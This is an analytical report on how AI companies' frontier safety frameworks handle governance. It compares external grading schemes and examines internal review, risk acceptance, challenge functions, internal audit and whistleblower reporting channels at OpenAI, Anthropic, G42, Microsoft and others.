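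Decision-making counts for 25% of the governance score, the advisory, audit and oversight groups for 20% each, culture for 10% and transparency for 5%. Internal audit is half of the audit group, so it counts for 10% of the governance score and 2.5% of the total. OpenAI scored zero on internal audit, and setting up a flawless internal audit department would raise its total score by 2.5 points. Having designated people who can challenge management counts for 3.3% of governance, the same as "tone from the top", which a company can earn largely by stating that it takes risk seriously. These two measures are unlikely to protect the public equally well.

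### One clause graded twice

One clause in G42's framework is graded differently under the two methods. In the passage that SaferAI quotes, G42 commits to producing internal reports with detailed results of its capability evaluations "at least once every six months" and to sharing the results with its Frontier AI Governance Board and Executive Leadership Committee. Despite its name, the Governance Board is a management committee, made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel.

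The clause fits SaferAI's criterion on gathering risk data and reporting it to senior management and the board, for which G42 scored 50%. The middle score makes sense because the clause sets a timetable, a defined subject and two named recipients. But the reports cover what the models can do, not whether the safeguards work, and neither recipient is the board of directors. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 75% with arrangements that include a separate report on safeguards.

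Under the 2024 rubric, the clause belongs to the compliance criterion, and a grader would go through the four indicators in turn.

- For ownership, the clause specifies who receives the reports but not who writes them.
- It contains nothing on incentives.
- For monitoring, the reports track the abilities of models, which is a different matter from whether staff follow the framework.
- For oversight, the clause does better, because an identified committee regularly sees the results. But the head of responsible AI may well supervise the same tests that the committee is supposed to oversee.

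A grade of D seems fair, since the clause partially satisfies the criterion but leaves major areas for improvement. However, Alaga and colleagues intended their rubric for whole frameworks, and G42 also promises internal and external audits of its compliance, which would raise the mark for monitoring.

G42 would need different changes to improve its two results, 50% from SaferAI and a D for compliance, even though the results look compatible. It could reach 75% from SaferAI by adding a report on safeguards and sending everything to the directors. A better mark for compliance would require making somebody responsible for the reports and giving them a reason to write honest ones. G42 could make both sets of changes without specifying what happens after a bad report, so four executives could read that a model had become dangerous and take no action.

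### Grading evidence of conduct

Wang and colleagues used their thirty yes-or-no indicators to grade evidence of what companies did, not how their policies were worded. They accepted only material the companies had published themselves.

Their indicator on empowering trust and safety teams comes closest to governance. A company passed if its documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Total scores can therefore mislead readers about governance, since OpenAI had the highest total, 83%, but failed this indicator, while Inflection passed it with a total of 37%.

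Wang and colleagues give the average total as 52% in the abstract on the conference's website and 53% in the paper itself, and the sixteen scores they list average 52.5%. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them don't make models that generate such content and passed automatically. These passes raised their totals and the overall average, even though the companies had done nothing to earn them.

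In February 2025, just after the deadline for the Seoul commitments, The Midas Project (2025) published its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded how well the sixteen original signatories had followed through. The tracker found that most of them, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every component of the commitments. Meta had published a framework that month and xAI a draft, so publishing a document did not by itself count as full compliance.

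This kind of test works for checking whether companies kept their word, but it can't be stricter than the commitment itself, and the Seoul text requires very little on governance.

### The AI Safety Index

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gather the evidence, and seven outside experts each grade every domain from A to F, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and keeps the individual grades confidential.

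The index has no separate grade for governance sections, because the experts grade whole domains and a framework's governance section is only one indicator in the "Safety Frameworks" domain, alongside risk identification, analysis and treatment. The "Governance & Accountability" domain covers other things. One of its four indicators is the company's structure and mandate, and the other three concern whistleblowing: how openly the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up.

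The table gives the governance grades from the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions, together with two other grades from the latest.

| Company | Governance, July 2025 | Governance, Dec 2025 | Governance, July 2026 | Frameworks, July 2026 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B- | B | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C- | C+ | C | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D | C- | C- | C | C (2.01) |
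| Meta | D- | D | D+ | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D+ | D | F | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D+ | D- | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | C- | D | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | F | F (0.33) |

Small changes in these letter grades mean little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's December edition to C in July because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the 2.3 boundary between the two grades. xAI's drop from C- to F on governance within a year is harder to dismiss. The governance indicators did not change between the last two editions, though the experts may have weighed them differently.

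The Future of Life Institute gives Z.ai and Alibaba each a D- on safety frameworks, although neither has published one. It says these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. It offers the same explanation for DeepSeek, another Chinese company with no published framework, but gives it an F.

The institute also sends companies a survey, which can reveal facts that no framework contains. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies answered. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they are also the bottom four in the ranking. Companies with little to show may prefer not to answer, or not answering may have lowered their grades, and the grades alone don't show which explanation is right.

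Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its experts share serious concerns about advanced AI. These views probably lower the grades overall more than they change how the companies rank. An expert who thinks nobody should be building such systems yet will mark every company down, but has no obvious reason to prefer Meta to xAI.

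Mistral objects to the index's ranking. It told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that publish their models' weights, which let customers add their own controls and let outsiders examine the model. This argument is somewhat persuasive for technical safety but much less so for governance, because people who download a model cannot learn from it who at Mistral decided to release it or whether anyone was free to object.

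### Why the rankings conflict

Google DeepMind and Meta show how far the graders can differ.

| Grader | What it grades | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | The text of the framework | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices more broadly | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Policies, research, conduct and survey answers | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 77% (Google) | 67% |

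Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind only in SaferAI's study, where the two are effectively tied. Meta's average across the four parts is about three-quarters of a point higher. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 10% for internal audit and Microsoft 50%. If Google DeepMind had also received 50%, it would have gained a full point and probably taken the lead. The near tie still needs explaining, because AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI developers, gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score.

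Critics' grades differ mainly because they assess different material. SaferAI ignored model cards and research papers, which AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute take into account. It reasoned that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did once. Google DeepMind's safety research therefore does not raise its score in SaferAI's study, and it loses marks for discretionary language. Meta gains marks for its framework, which sets out how particular disasters might unfold and how the company will monitor its models after release.

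The same difference leads to an even sharper disagreement over xAI. SaferAI gave the company 75% for "speak-up culture", among the best scores on that criterion, because xAI's framework promised to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for governance. Three of the institute's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and it also considers how companies have behaved. The two grades use evidence from different times, but both could be right even if it all came from the same day, because a company with a bad record can still write a good promise.

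Some of the remaining difference between SaferAI's grades and the Future of Life Institute's comes from timing. Several companies have issued new versions of their frameworks since SaferAI scored them, and the Future of Life Institute considered evidence up to June 2026, so the two sets of grades partly cover different versions.

SaferAI's governance scores are the most relevant to whether a governance section describes a real mechanism, and its written reasons are more useful than the scores. AI Lab Watch and the index are better guides to whether a company takes safety seriously in general, which readers can't judge from its governance section. An average of all the grades would not be a good guide to either.

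### What documents cannot reveal

Careful graders disagree even about the same text. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but random answers would have matched about half the time, since the questions were yes-or-no with roughly as many yeses as noes. The scorers were therefore about midway between chance and perfect agreement before the whole team discussed the disputed cases.

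SaferAI's process gives no comparable figure because its reviewers checked scores a colleague had already assigned, and people who start from someone else's number tend to stay near it. The index keeps its experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts disagreed. A gap of a few points between two companies on any of these scales is best disregarded.

Published grades also contain simple mistakes. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be correct. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and the other two met at most one each, so the average is at most 16.7%.

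More seriously, adding up scores hides the fact that a necessary step is missing. Suppose a testing team reports honestly and a safety committee objects in writing, but the chief executive is free to ignore the objection. The first two steps might each earn 90%, and the average would look respectable, but the product could still launch. OpenAI's governance score of 35% combines some of the highest marks in the study with several zeros, and NVIDIA reached 23% with middling marks on many criteria. A reader can't learn from either total whether an objection at that company could stop a launch.

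Public grades can also change what companies write. SaferAI hopes that companies will copy each other's best clauses, and Alaga and colleagues hope for a race to the top. Both also worry that companies will make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation. A published checklist makes this easy. A policy team could raise its framework's score by adding a risk officer, a committee and an annual audit to the text before the company had hired anyone.

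Public documents contain little information about incentives and autonomy, the indicators that matter most for whether people speak up. A company is unlikely to write that its head of risk depends on the chief executive for promotion, or that the last person who delayed a launch now works in another department. An auditor could find this out by reading contracts and interviewing staff, which is why Alaga and colleagues include audits among their methods. They point out that an audit requires the company's full cooperation and that the auditors would probably have to sign confidentiality agreements. The public might then get a well-founded grade without the evidence for it, whereas SaferAI can publish all its evidence because none of it was secret.

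## Internal review: who advises, who decides and who can object

During internal review, a company's staff examine the evidence on a model's risks before the company decides to train or release it. Frameworks divide four powers among these staff: to advise, to veto, to approve, and to accept residual risk (the risk that remains once safeguards are in place). Whether a staff member's objection can stop a launch depends on which of these powers they hold.

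Suppose a company wants to release a coding model that is good at breaking into computer systems, but its head of risk thinks the safeguards are too weak.

| Power | What the head of risk can do with it | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Tell the chief executive not to release the model | The release can go ahead |
| Veto | Forbid the release | The release can go ahead |
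| Approve | Withhold a signature that the release needs | The release waits |
| Accept residual risk | Decide whether the remaining danger is tolerable, and answer for that decision | Nobody has taken responsibility for the remaining danger |

You can tell which power a framework gives someone by what happens if they don't act. A launch has to wait for someone who must approve it, but it can go ahead without an adviser's input. Accepting residual risk also takes a different kind of judgement from measuring it. An engineer can measure that a filter stops 99 of 100 harmful requests, but someone has to decide whether the risk to the public from the one it misses is acceptable.

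Companies do a much better job of describing who decides than who objects. In SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for their rules on whether a model may go ahead. Seven scored 10% or less for a challenge function, meaning a person or body whose job is to object to management's risk decisions.

### A model's route through OpenAI

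Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, contains the company's most detailed account of its internal review. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and some that only its employees will use. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

The coding model would first go through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and the report goes to the Safety Advisory Group.

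OpenAI does not specify in the framework who writes this report, so an outsider can't tell from the framework whether the people who prepare the evidence have changed. This omission matters more now that the status of OpenAI's preparedness team is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, as well as OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

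Suppose the coding model scores just below the level that suggests High capability in cybersecurity. The group can conclude that the model has not reached the threshold and recommend nothing further. It can also conclude the opposite, because it weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to carry out attacks with the model's help.

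If the experts succeed and the group decides the model is High, the next document is a Safeguards Report. It should list the ways severe harm could happen, match each to the safeguards meant to prevent it, and describe how well those safeguards work. It should also estimate the remaining risk and note any gaps in the evidence. For the coding model, the report might argue that criminals will struggle to get past its refusals, that monitors will catch most of those who do, and that only verified customers will get the strongest version.

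The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. OpenAI asks the group to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This instruction is sensible when a small fix would be enough, but it may make members reluctant to recommend a long delay.

The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk. The framework calls this person "OpenAI Leadership". The board can reverse the decision.

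The Safety Advisory Group mostly advises, but it makes a few decisions itself, such as approving the threat models. It is less clear who finally decides whether a model is High, because the group makes that determination but leadership makes "all final decisions". OpenAI is required to have strong safeguards before release only once a model reaches High, so if the chief executive could overrule that finding, he could also remove the requirement.

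### What OpenAI has changed since 2025

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached that threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Version 2 still appeared to be the latest published edition in late November 2026. OpenAI hadn't promised an update, but its published rules on who reviews such a model date from before it had a comparable one.

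OpenAI described newer practices in a separate document published on 18 November. According to a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group may now review decisions at each of three stages: research, use by employees and public release.

This extends the group's reach, because version 2 dealt mainly with releases and covered models under development only when OpenAI's forecasts justified it. However, "may review" does not require the group to review anything, whereas version 2 made it responsible for reviewing the reports on every release the framework covered.

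The Safety Advisory Group now also decides whether OpenAI should publicly disclose a safety incident when staff disagree. This gives it more influence than a body that only advises the chief executive, though how much more depends on whether leadership can overrule the group on disclosure too.

### A model's route through Anthropic

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The two companies' processes differ mainly in what happens after staff have written the reports. SaferAI's quotations come from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force through most of 2025.

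If a model may be able to, for example, help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, Anthropic staff assess in a Capability Report whether it has crossed the relevant threshold. In a Safeguards Report, they assess whether the company's protections meet the standard for that threshold. Both reports go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, and the two "make the ultimate determination".

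| Stage | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Capability Report and Safeguards Report |
| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Internal teams and outside experts, largely at Anthropic's discretion |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a person they designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Oversight from above | A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision and reports |

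Anthropic had no standing group of advisers under this arrangement, and SaferAI gave it 10% for an advisory committee, compared with 90% for OpenAI. For risk officers, SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% and OpenAI zero, because OpenAI's framework did not set up such a post.

These scores do not apply to Anthropic's present policy. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to unilaterally pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and the present policy drops that commitment. Without it, the people who receive a worrying report probably have more freedom to decide how to respond. SaferAI credits Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which lets outsiders challenge the reasons.

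### Accepting residual risk

An executive who accepts a risk on the public's behalf ought to have a limit, but all twelve frameworks scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company will tolerate. Companies use words like "acceptable" and "severe" without giving a test that an outsider could apply. If OpenAI's chief executive accepted a one in a thousand chance of a disaster, nobody could cite a published limit that the risk exceeded.

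OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do. The group also considers how much danger other companies' models already pose. If a rival has released an equally capable model with no protection, OpenAI's release adds less to the total risk. Before lowering its own requirements for this reason, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

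OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 improves on version 2 by requiring OpenAI to explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. For the coding model, OpenAI might accept the risk because outsiders have not found a reliable way around the model's refusals. If somebody then posted one online, staff could see from the document that the original reasoning no longer applied. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also commits to updating the model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined.

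Anthropic had a similar requirement in version 2.2. Before releasing a model that needed its stricter ASL-3 protections, it had to specify what evidence would show that the risk was staying within the accepted range, and how it would review this over time. Writing the conditions down beforehand makes it harder to dismiss unfavorable evidence later.

The weak point in OpenAI's new requirement is that it doesn't name a signatory. The document refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for who makes the decision, and the appendix gives that power to leadership. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the justification, but OpenAI doesn't commit to recording any disagreement by the group in it. To find such disagreement, an auditor would need to compare the justification with the group's own reasoning, which OpenAI separately commits to documenting.

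### When leadership decides without its advisers

The hardest clause to classify in OpenAI's framework concerns its Safety Advisory Group (SAG): "OpenAI Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". OpenAI adds that the group therefore cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out the discussion.

On a narrow reading, the group always gets a chance to review a model, but leadership can go ahead if the group takes too long. This fits the rest of the appendix, where the group makes recommendations on each covered release and leadership decides "informed by" them. On a broad reading, leadership can release the coding model without sending the group anything. The explanation about filibusters favours the narrow reading, but the permission contains no condition about delay, so a chief executive in a hurry could rely on the broad reading.

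The clause is also hard to justify as protection against delay. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one member can't hold it up. Leadership appoints every member, including the chair, for a one-year term that it can renew, so the group is unlikely to obstruct the chief executive for long. The greater danger is that members who want to be reappointed will object too little.

OpenAI also has a fast-track procedure for emergencies. If a severe risk develops suddenly, the group can process a report urgently while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

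Leadership may need to act without advice in an emergency. If the chief executive learns that customers are using a model to attack hospitals, they should be able to shut it down without waiting for a committee. But the need for speed in an emergency doesn't justify releasing a model without advice. OpenAI could let leadership stop or limit a model at any time, but require a written recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group before a release. It could also set a deadline for the recommendation so that reviews don't delay releases indefinitely.

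SaferAI gives 90% for having the group and 50% for its ability to challenge management, and that gap seems right. The group has a defined task and sees the evidence, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. This makes it harder to bypass the group quietly, but a company would be most tempted to skip the review when it expected an objection.

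### Can an officer who approves decisions challenge anyone?

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving relevant training and release decisions. The officer was also responsible for overseeing how the company carried out the policy, including whether it gave the policy enough resources. SaferAI could not tell whether the officer's job was to own the risk or to challenge those who did.

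The combination has some advantages, because a product team can't ignore someone whose approval it needs, as it could an adviser. The officer can send back a thin report and withhold approval until the testers have done more work. If a release requires both the officer and the chief executive to agree, the officer may even be able to stop the chief executive. The text SaferAI quotes gives the decision to both of them but doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. If the chief executive can overrule the officer, the officer's role in the decision is only advisory.

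The arrangement fails when the officer's own judgement is at fault. Suppose the officer approves a release in May, and in July an engineer notices that the Safeguards Report left out a test the policy required. The officer, who oversees compliance, would then have to investigate their own approval. Even an honest officer will tend to think the missing test was unimportant, because they thought the evidence was good enough in May.

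Anthropic anticipated part of this problem by planning to send reports about the officer's own conduct to members of the board. This helps if the officer has broken a rule, but it is less useful when an approval followed every rule and rested on a poor reading of the evidence, because employees then have no obvious misconduct to report.

An officer with both jobs can challenge the teams below them, and perhaps the chief executive, but cannot independently challenge their own approvals. SaferAI's scores fit this conclusion, since SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for its officer but only 25% for a challenge function. Anthropic asked for internal feedback only in some circumstances, and no standing body was responsible for arguing against the two people who made the decision.

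OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a milder form of the same conflict because it advises on releases and also oversees whether the company follows the framework. Leadership makes the final decision, so the group can criticise that decision without criticising itself. But if the group had missed a flaw in the evidence, it would be reviewing its own advice.

### Committees and executives at other companies

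The median score was 0% for both a management risk committee and an executive risk officer. The table gives SaferAI's scores for eight of the twelve companies, based on the editions it assessed.

| Company | Management risk committee | Risk officer | Challenge function | Rules for go/no-go decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Amazon | 10% | 0% | 10% or less | 75% |
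| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 25% | 10% or less | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 50% or more |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |

OpenAI has a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, but SaferAI counted it under a separate criterion for advisory bodies and gave OpenAI a zero for a management committee.

SaferAI gave G42's Frontier AI Governance Board 90% because the company specified its four members, who work in responsible AI, technology risk and law. None of their titles suggests responsibility for sales or product launches, so they may find it easier to support a delay. But they may not be independent of each other. The head of responsible AI may well report to the chief responsible AI officer, and would then have to contradict their boss to object. SaferAI gave G42 only 50% for a challenge function, reasoning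 that the board "plausibly" advises and challenges management.

Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. It scored 75% for risk ownership, the highest score on that criterion. Clear ownership helps prevent a dangerous result from passing between departments without anyone acting on it. But an executive who owns a risk and faces a deadline has reasons to accept that risk. Microsoft scored 10% or less for a challenge function, which suggests that it has described who makes these decisions in much more detail than who questions them.

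Amazon has the clearest procedure for reporting alarming test results. Its testers must report them to the chief security officer and the lawyers as well as to the head of model development, so the others will know even if the head of model development ignores the report in order to finish the model. The clause doesn't give them a right to stop anything. SaferAI scored Amazon 50% and xAI 0% for this kind of reporting.

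It is harder to identify a particular person who could object at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind had removed the names of its councils by version 3.0. Meta received partial credit for mentioning a leadership team, and it consults outside experts "where relevant". Both companies have since issued new editions. In June 2026, xAI promised to make sure that large-scale risks are acceptable, but it did not say who at the company would judge this.

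NVIDIA instead has its risk staff interview engineering teams about what the models can do and what might go wrong, an approach that earned it 50% for a challenge function. Engineers may mention worries in conversation that they would not put in a formal report. NVIDIA also commits to regular safety drills, which test whether people know whom to call and whether the person they call can act.

In 2025, OpenAI gave drills a lower priority in favour of continuously testing its safeguards. Such testing can reveal that a filter fails, but not whether the manager on duty knows who is authorised to switch off the model. By May 2026, OpenAI had an incident response plan with procedures for judging how serious an incident is and notifying "appropriate internal teams". The plan gives staff a way to raise the alarm, though the published summary doesn't identify the executives whom the alarm would ultimately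 reach.

### The case for a single decision-maker

There are good reasons to give one person the final decision. If a release goes wrong, the board knows whom to question and, if necessary, dismiss, whereas committee members can each claim that they relied on the others. A committee may also settle on a compromise that none of its members would defend alone, such as releasing a model with half the safeguards the risk team wanted. One person can also respond to a sudden danger faster than a committee can.

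This is a strong argument against making a committee vote on every release, but a much weaker one against having advisers, because a single person can hear an objection and still make the decision. Requiring written answers to the Safety Advisory Group's objections would still leave OpenAI's chief executive responsible for the decision.

Fast decisions matter most when a company needs to stop something. Delaying a release also has drawbacks, since customers wait, rivals may catch up, and security teams go without a tool that could help them find flaws. But a company usually knows weeks ahead that a release is coming, so it can schedule the review. If the evidence arrives only the night before the release, the problem is poor planning, and a faster decision-maker won't fix it.

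The benefit of clarity also depends on people knowing who decided. OpenAI's definition of leadership includes anyone the chief executive designates, so the public can't tell from the framework who accepted the risk of a particular model. The company could fix this by identifying the decision-maker in the public report on each major release, where it already promises to explain its reasons.

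## Internal audit and channels for reporting violations

Someone other than whoever makes the final decision on a release needs to check later whether the process behind it worked. Internal audit gives this job to staff who had no part in the decision and who report to the board of directors rather than to the people they check.

Internal reviewers examine a particular model before its release, while internal auditors examine how the company handles models in general, for example by checking what happened to each objection to the last three releases. Auditors don't recommend for or against a release, because they would then share responsibility for a decision they may later have to audit.

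### What auditors would check

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) adapt the internal audit methods of banks and listed companies to AI developers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They found little evidence that anyone currently audits whether developers follow their own frameworks. Outside testers examine particular capabilities and safeguards, and certifiers examine security, but the organisation around the models is mostly unchecked. The paper is a design study, so its ratings of cost and disruption are judgements rather than measurements from audits at AI companies.

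In the procedure the paper describes, a chief audit executive lists the company's main risks and traces how each could lead to harm. If criminals might use a model for cyberattacks, for example, the company could prevent or limit the harm through its tests of hacking ability, filters on the model's answers, monitoring of customers, response to incidents and decision on whether to release the model. Each of these could be audited. The executive proposes an audit plan focused on the areas where the most risk remains after safeguards, and the board approves it. The paper's sample plan allots 100 days to the tests of hacking ability, 100 to the filters and 80 to incident response.

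| Level of audit | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests detect dangerous abilities and filters block harmful answers | Fast | High |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live use | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information, and follow the framework | Slowly | Low |

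Governance audits are cheap because they rely mainly on documents and interviews, but a company can pass one and still be unsafe. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Its risk registers and incident policies would have satisfied an auditor who looked only at policies, yet its staff had left known security flaws unpatched. Model audits have the opposite weakness, since they can measure how often a filter fails but not whether anyone considered that figure before the release. Combining all three levels of audit gives the most durable assurance but costs the most.

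The paper may overestimate how long governance findings stay accurate. Its reason is that companies rarely change who decides and who oversees. But Google DeepMind removed the names of its councils between one version of its framework and the next, and Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy since version 2.2, so an audit of who approves releases could be out of date within months.

An audit should end in findings that somebody has to act on. In an invented example from the paper, auditors discover that a company deletes conversation logs before investigators can use them to find the cause of an incident. They recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, for example 90 days. Management replies with a plan and a deadline, a team takes responsibility, and the auditors later ask for evidence that the team made the change. The auditors can't stop a release. If management ignores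 them, they can only tell the board, so their influence depends on whether the board is willing to act.

### Staff, timing and access

Internal auditors know how the company's teams work in practice, and they can examine sensitive material without taking it outside the company. But outsiders may not trust a company to assess itself. The people with the right technical skills also tend to come from the teams they would audit, so they need a cooling-off period before they examine controls they helped design.

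A company can instead hire an outside firm to do its internal auditing. The work still counts as internal audit if the firm carries out the company's audit plan and reports to its board. An outside firm is quick to set up and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, needs access to the company's secrets, and may want to sell it consulting services.

Gomez and colleagues think a company has the most flexibility when it keeps a chief audit executive on staff and brings in specialists for particular audits. A young company doesn't have to start with this arrangement. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

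In other industries, auditors typically examine high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. The paper cites an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between one annual audit and the next. It therefore recommends a mixture:

- annual audits for governance and for systems that change slowly;
- more frequent audits of the highest-risk areas, particularly after serious incidents;
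- unscheduled reviews, taking six to eight weeks, when an unexpected problem appears;
- automated checks that run continuously on some technical controls.

The audit plan needs updating during the year, for example every quarter, but this mostly takes up the chief audit executive's time. The audits take more work because safety staff have to give interviews, find documents and fix problems. Auditing them every quarter could take them away from keeping the models safe. Even the fast reviews are too slow to catch a problem with a model that the company plans to release next week.

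Deciding what auditors can access is the most difficult part of designing an audit. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to decide, and written procedures show how a control is supposed to work. To find out whether staff follow the procedures, auditors also need interviews and incident records. Some audits of models require system logs or even the model's weights, and theft of the weights could be catastrophic.

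Companies can reduce this danger by letting auditors work in a secure environment from which they can't copy anything, or by limiting how long they have access and how many queries they can run. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, limited access of this kind to the internal reasoning of two models. If a company can't provide enough evidence even with these precautions, its auditors should say openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

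However, secrecy is a poor reason to refuse a governance audit. Gomez and colleagues suggest several tests, including looking for releases that went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns. Auditors could do this using minutes, emails and interviews, without access to the model weights.

### Is one sentence about auditors enough?

SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored seven of the twelve companies 0% for internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA probably have internal auditors, as is standard at companies listed on stock exchanges. The zeros mean that their frameworks don't give those auditors a role.

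Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework falls under its wider corporate governance, "including independent internal audit". This statement arguably counts as a mechanism because it refers to an existing department, which presumably has trained staff and can report to the board. That makes it stronger than a start-up's promise to create an audit team in the future.

Internal auditors choose their subjects according to risk, and Microsoft's sentence doesn't require them to audit the framework. They could spend three years on accounting and cloud security without reviewing it, and Microsoft would still have kept its commitment. The sentence identifies an actor but no trigger, duty, effect or record, so it fails the five-part test. Microsoft could fix this by adding that its auditors check every year whether the company followed the framework and whether the safeguards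 work, and that management must respond to their findings in writing to the board.

G42's clause is closer to a mechanism than Microsoft's, although it scored only 25%, half of Microsoft's score. G42 commits to "independent internal audits to verify compliance with our policy", which gives the auditors a definite task. SaferAI marked it down because compliance with a policy doesn't show that the safeguards are effective. The clause is narrow, so that criticism is fair, but Microsoft's is so vague that SaferAI couldn't tell whether its auditors look at AI safeguards at all.

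Anthropic also scored 25%, for independent validation of its threat models and risk assessments and for internal reviews of compliance. Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10% each. xAI promised to review its own adherence regularly but did not make the reviewers independent.

Anthropic's score is for an old version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to "regularly conduct an internal review" of how it carries out the policy. The clause doesn't specify who does this, how often, or who sees the results. Since the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy, reviewers who worked for that officer would be checking their own boss's work. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, which partly makes up for the lack of an internal auditor.

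### How a reporting channel works

Auditors mostly follow a schedule, but an engineer may find out within hours that a colleague skipped a safety test. A reporting channel lets the engineer tell someone who can investigate. Few people will use it if they expect to be punished for it, so the details of how it protects them matter.

Anonymity makes it harder for a manager to punish an employee who reports a violation, though in a small team the content of a report may reveal who wrote it. Protection from retaliation covers people who sign their names or whose colleagues guess who they are. Employees also need a way to report that bypasses the person they are accusing, so that executives can't investigate their own misconduct. The company must not use contracts to keep people quiet. A non-disparagement clause, which forbids someone to criticise the company, can silence employees long after they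 leave.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed breaches, document its findings and protect the person who made the report. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and is told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

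This clause nearly passes the five-part test. Its main omission is that it doesn't say who investigates. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member, but the clause also lacks a special route for reports about the chief executive, who approves the company's risk reports together with that officer.

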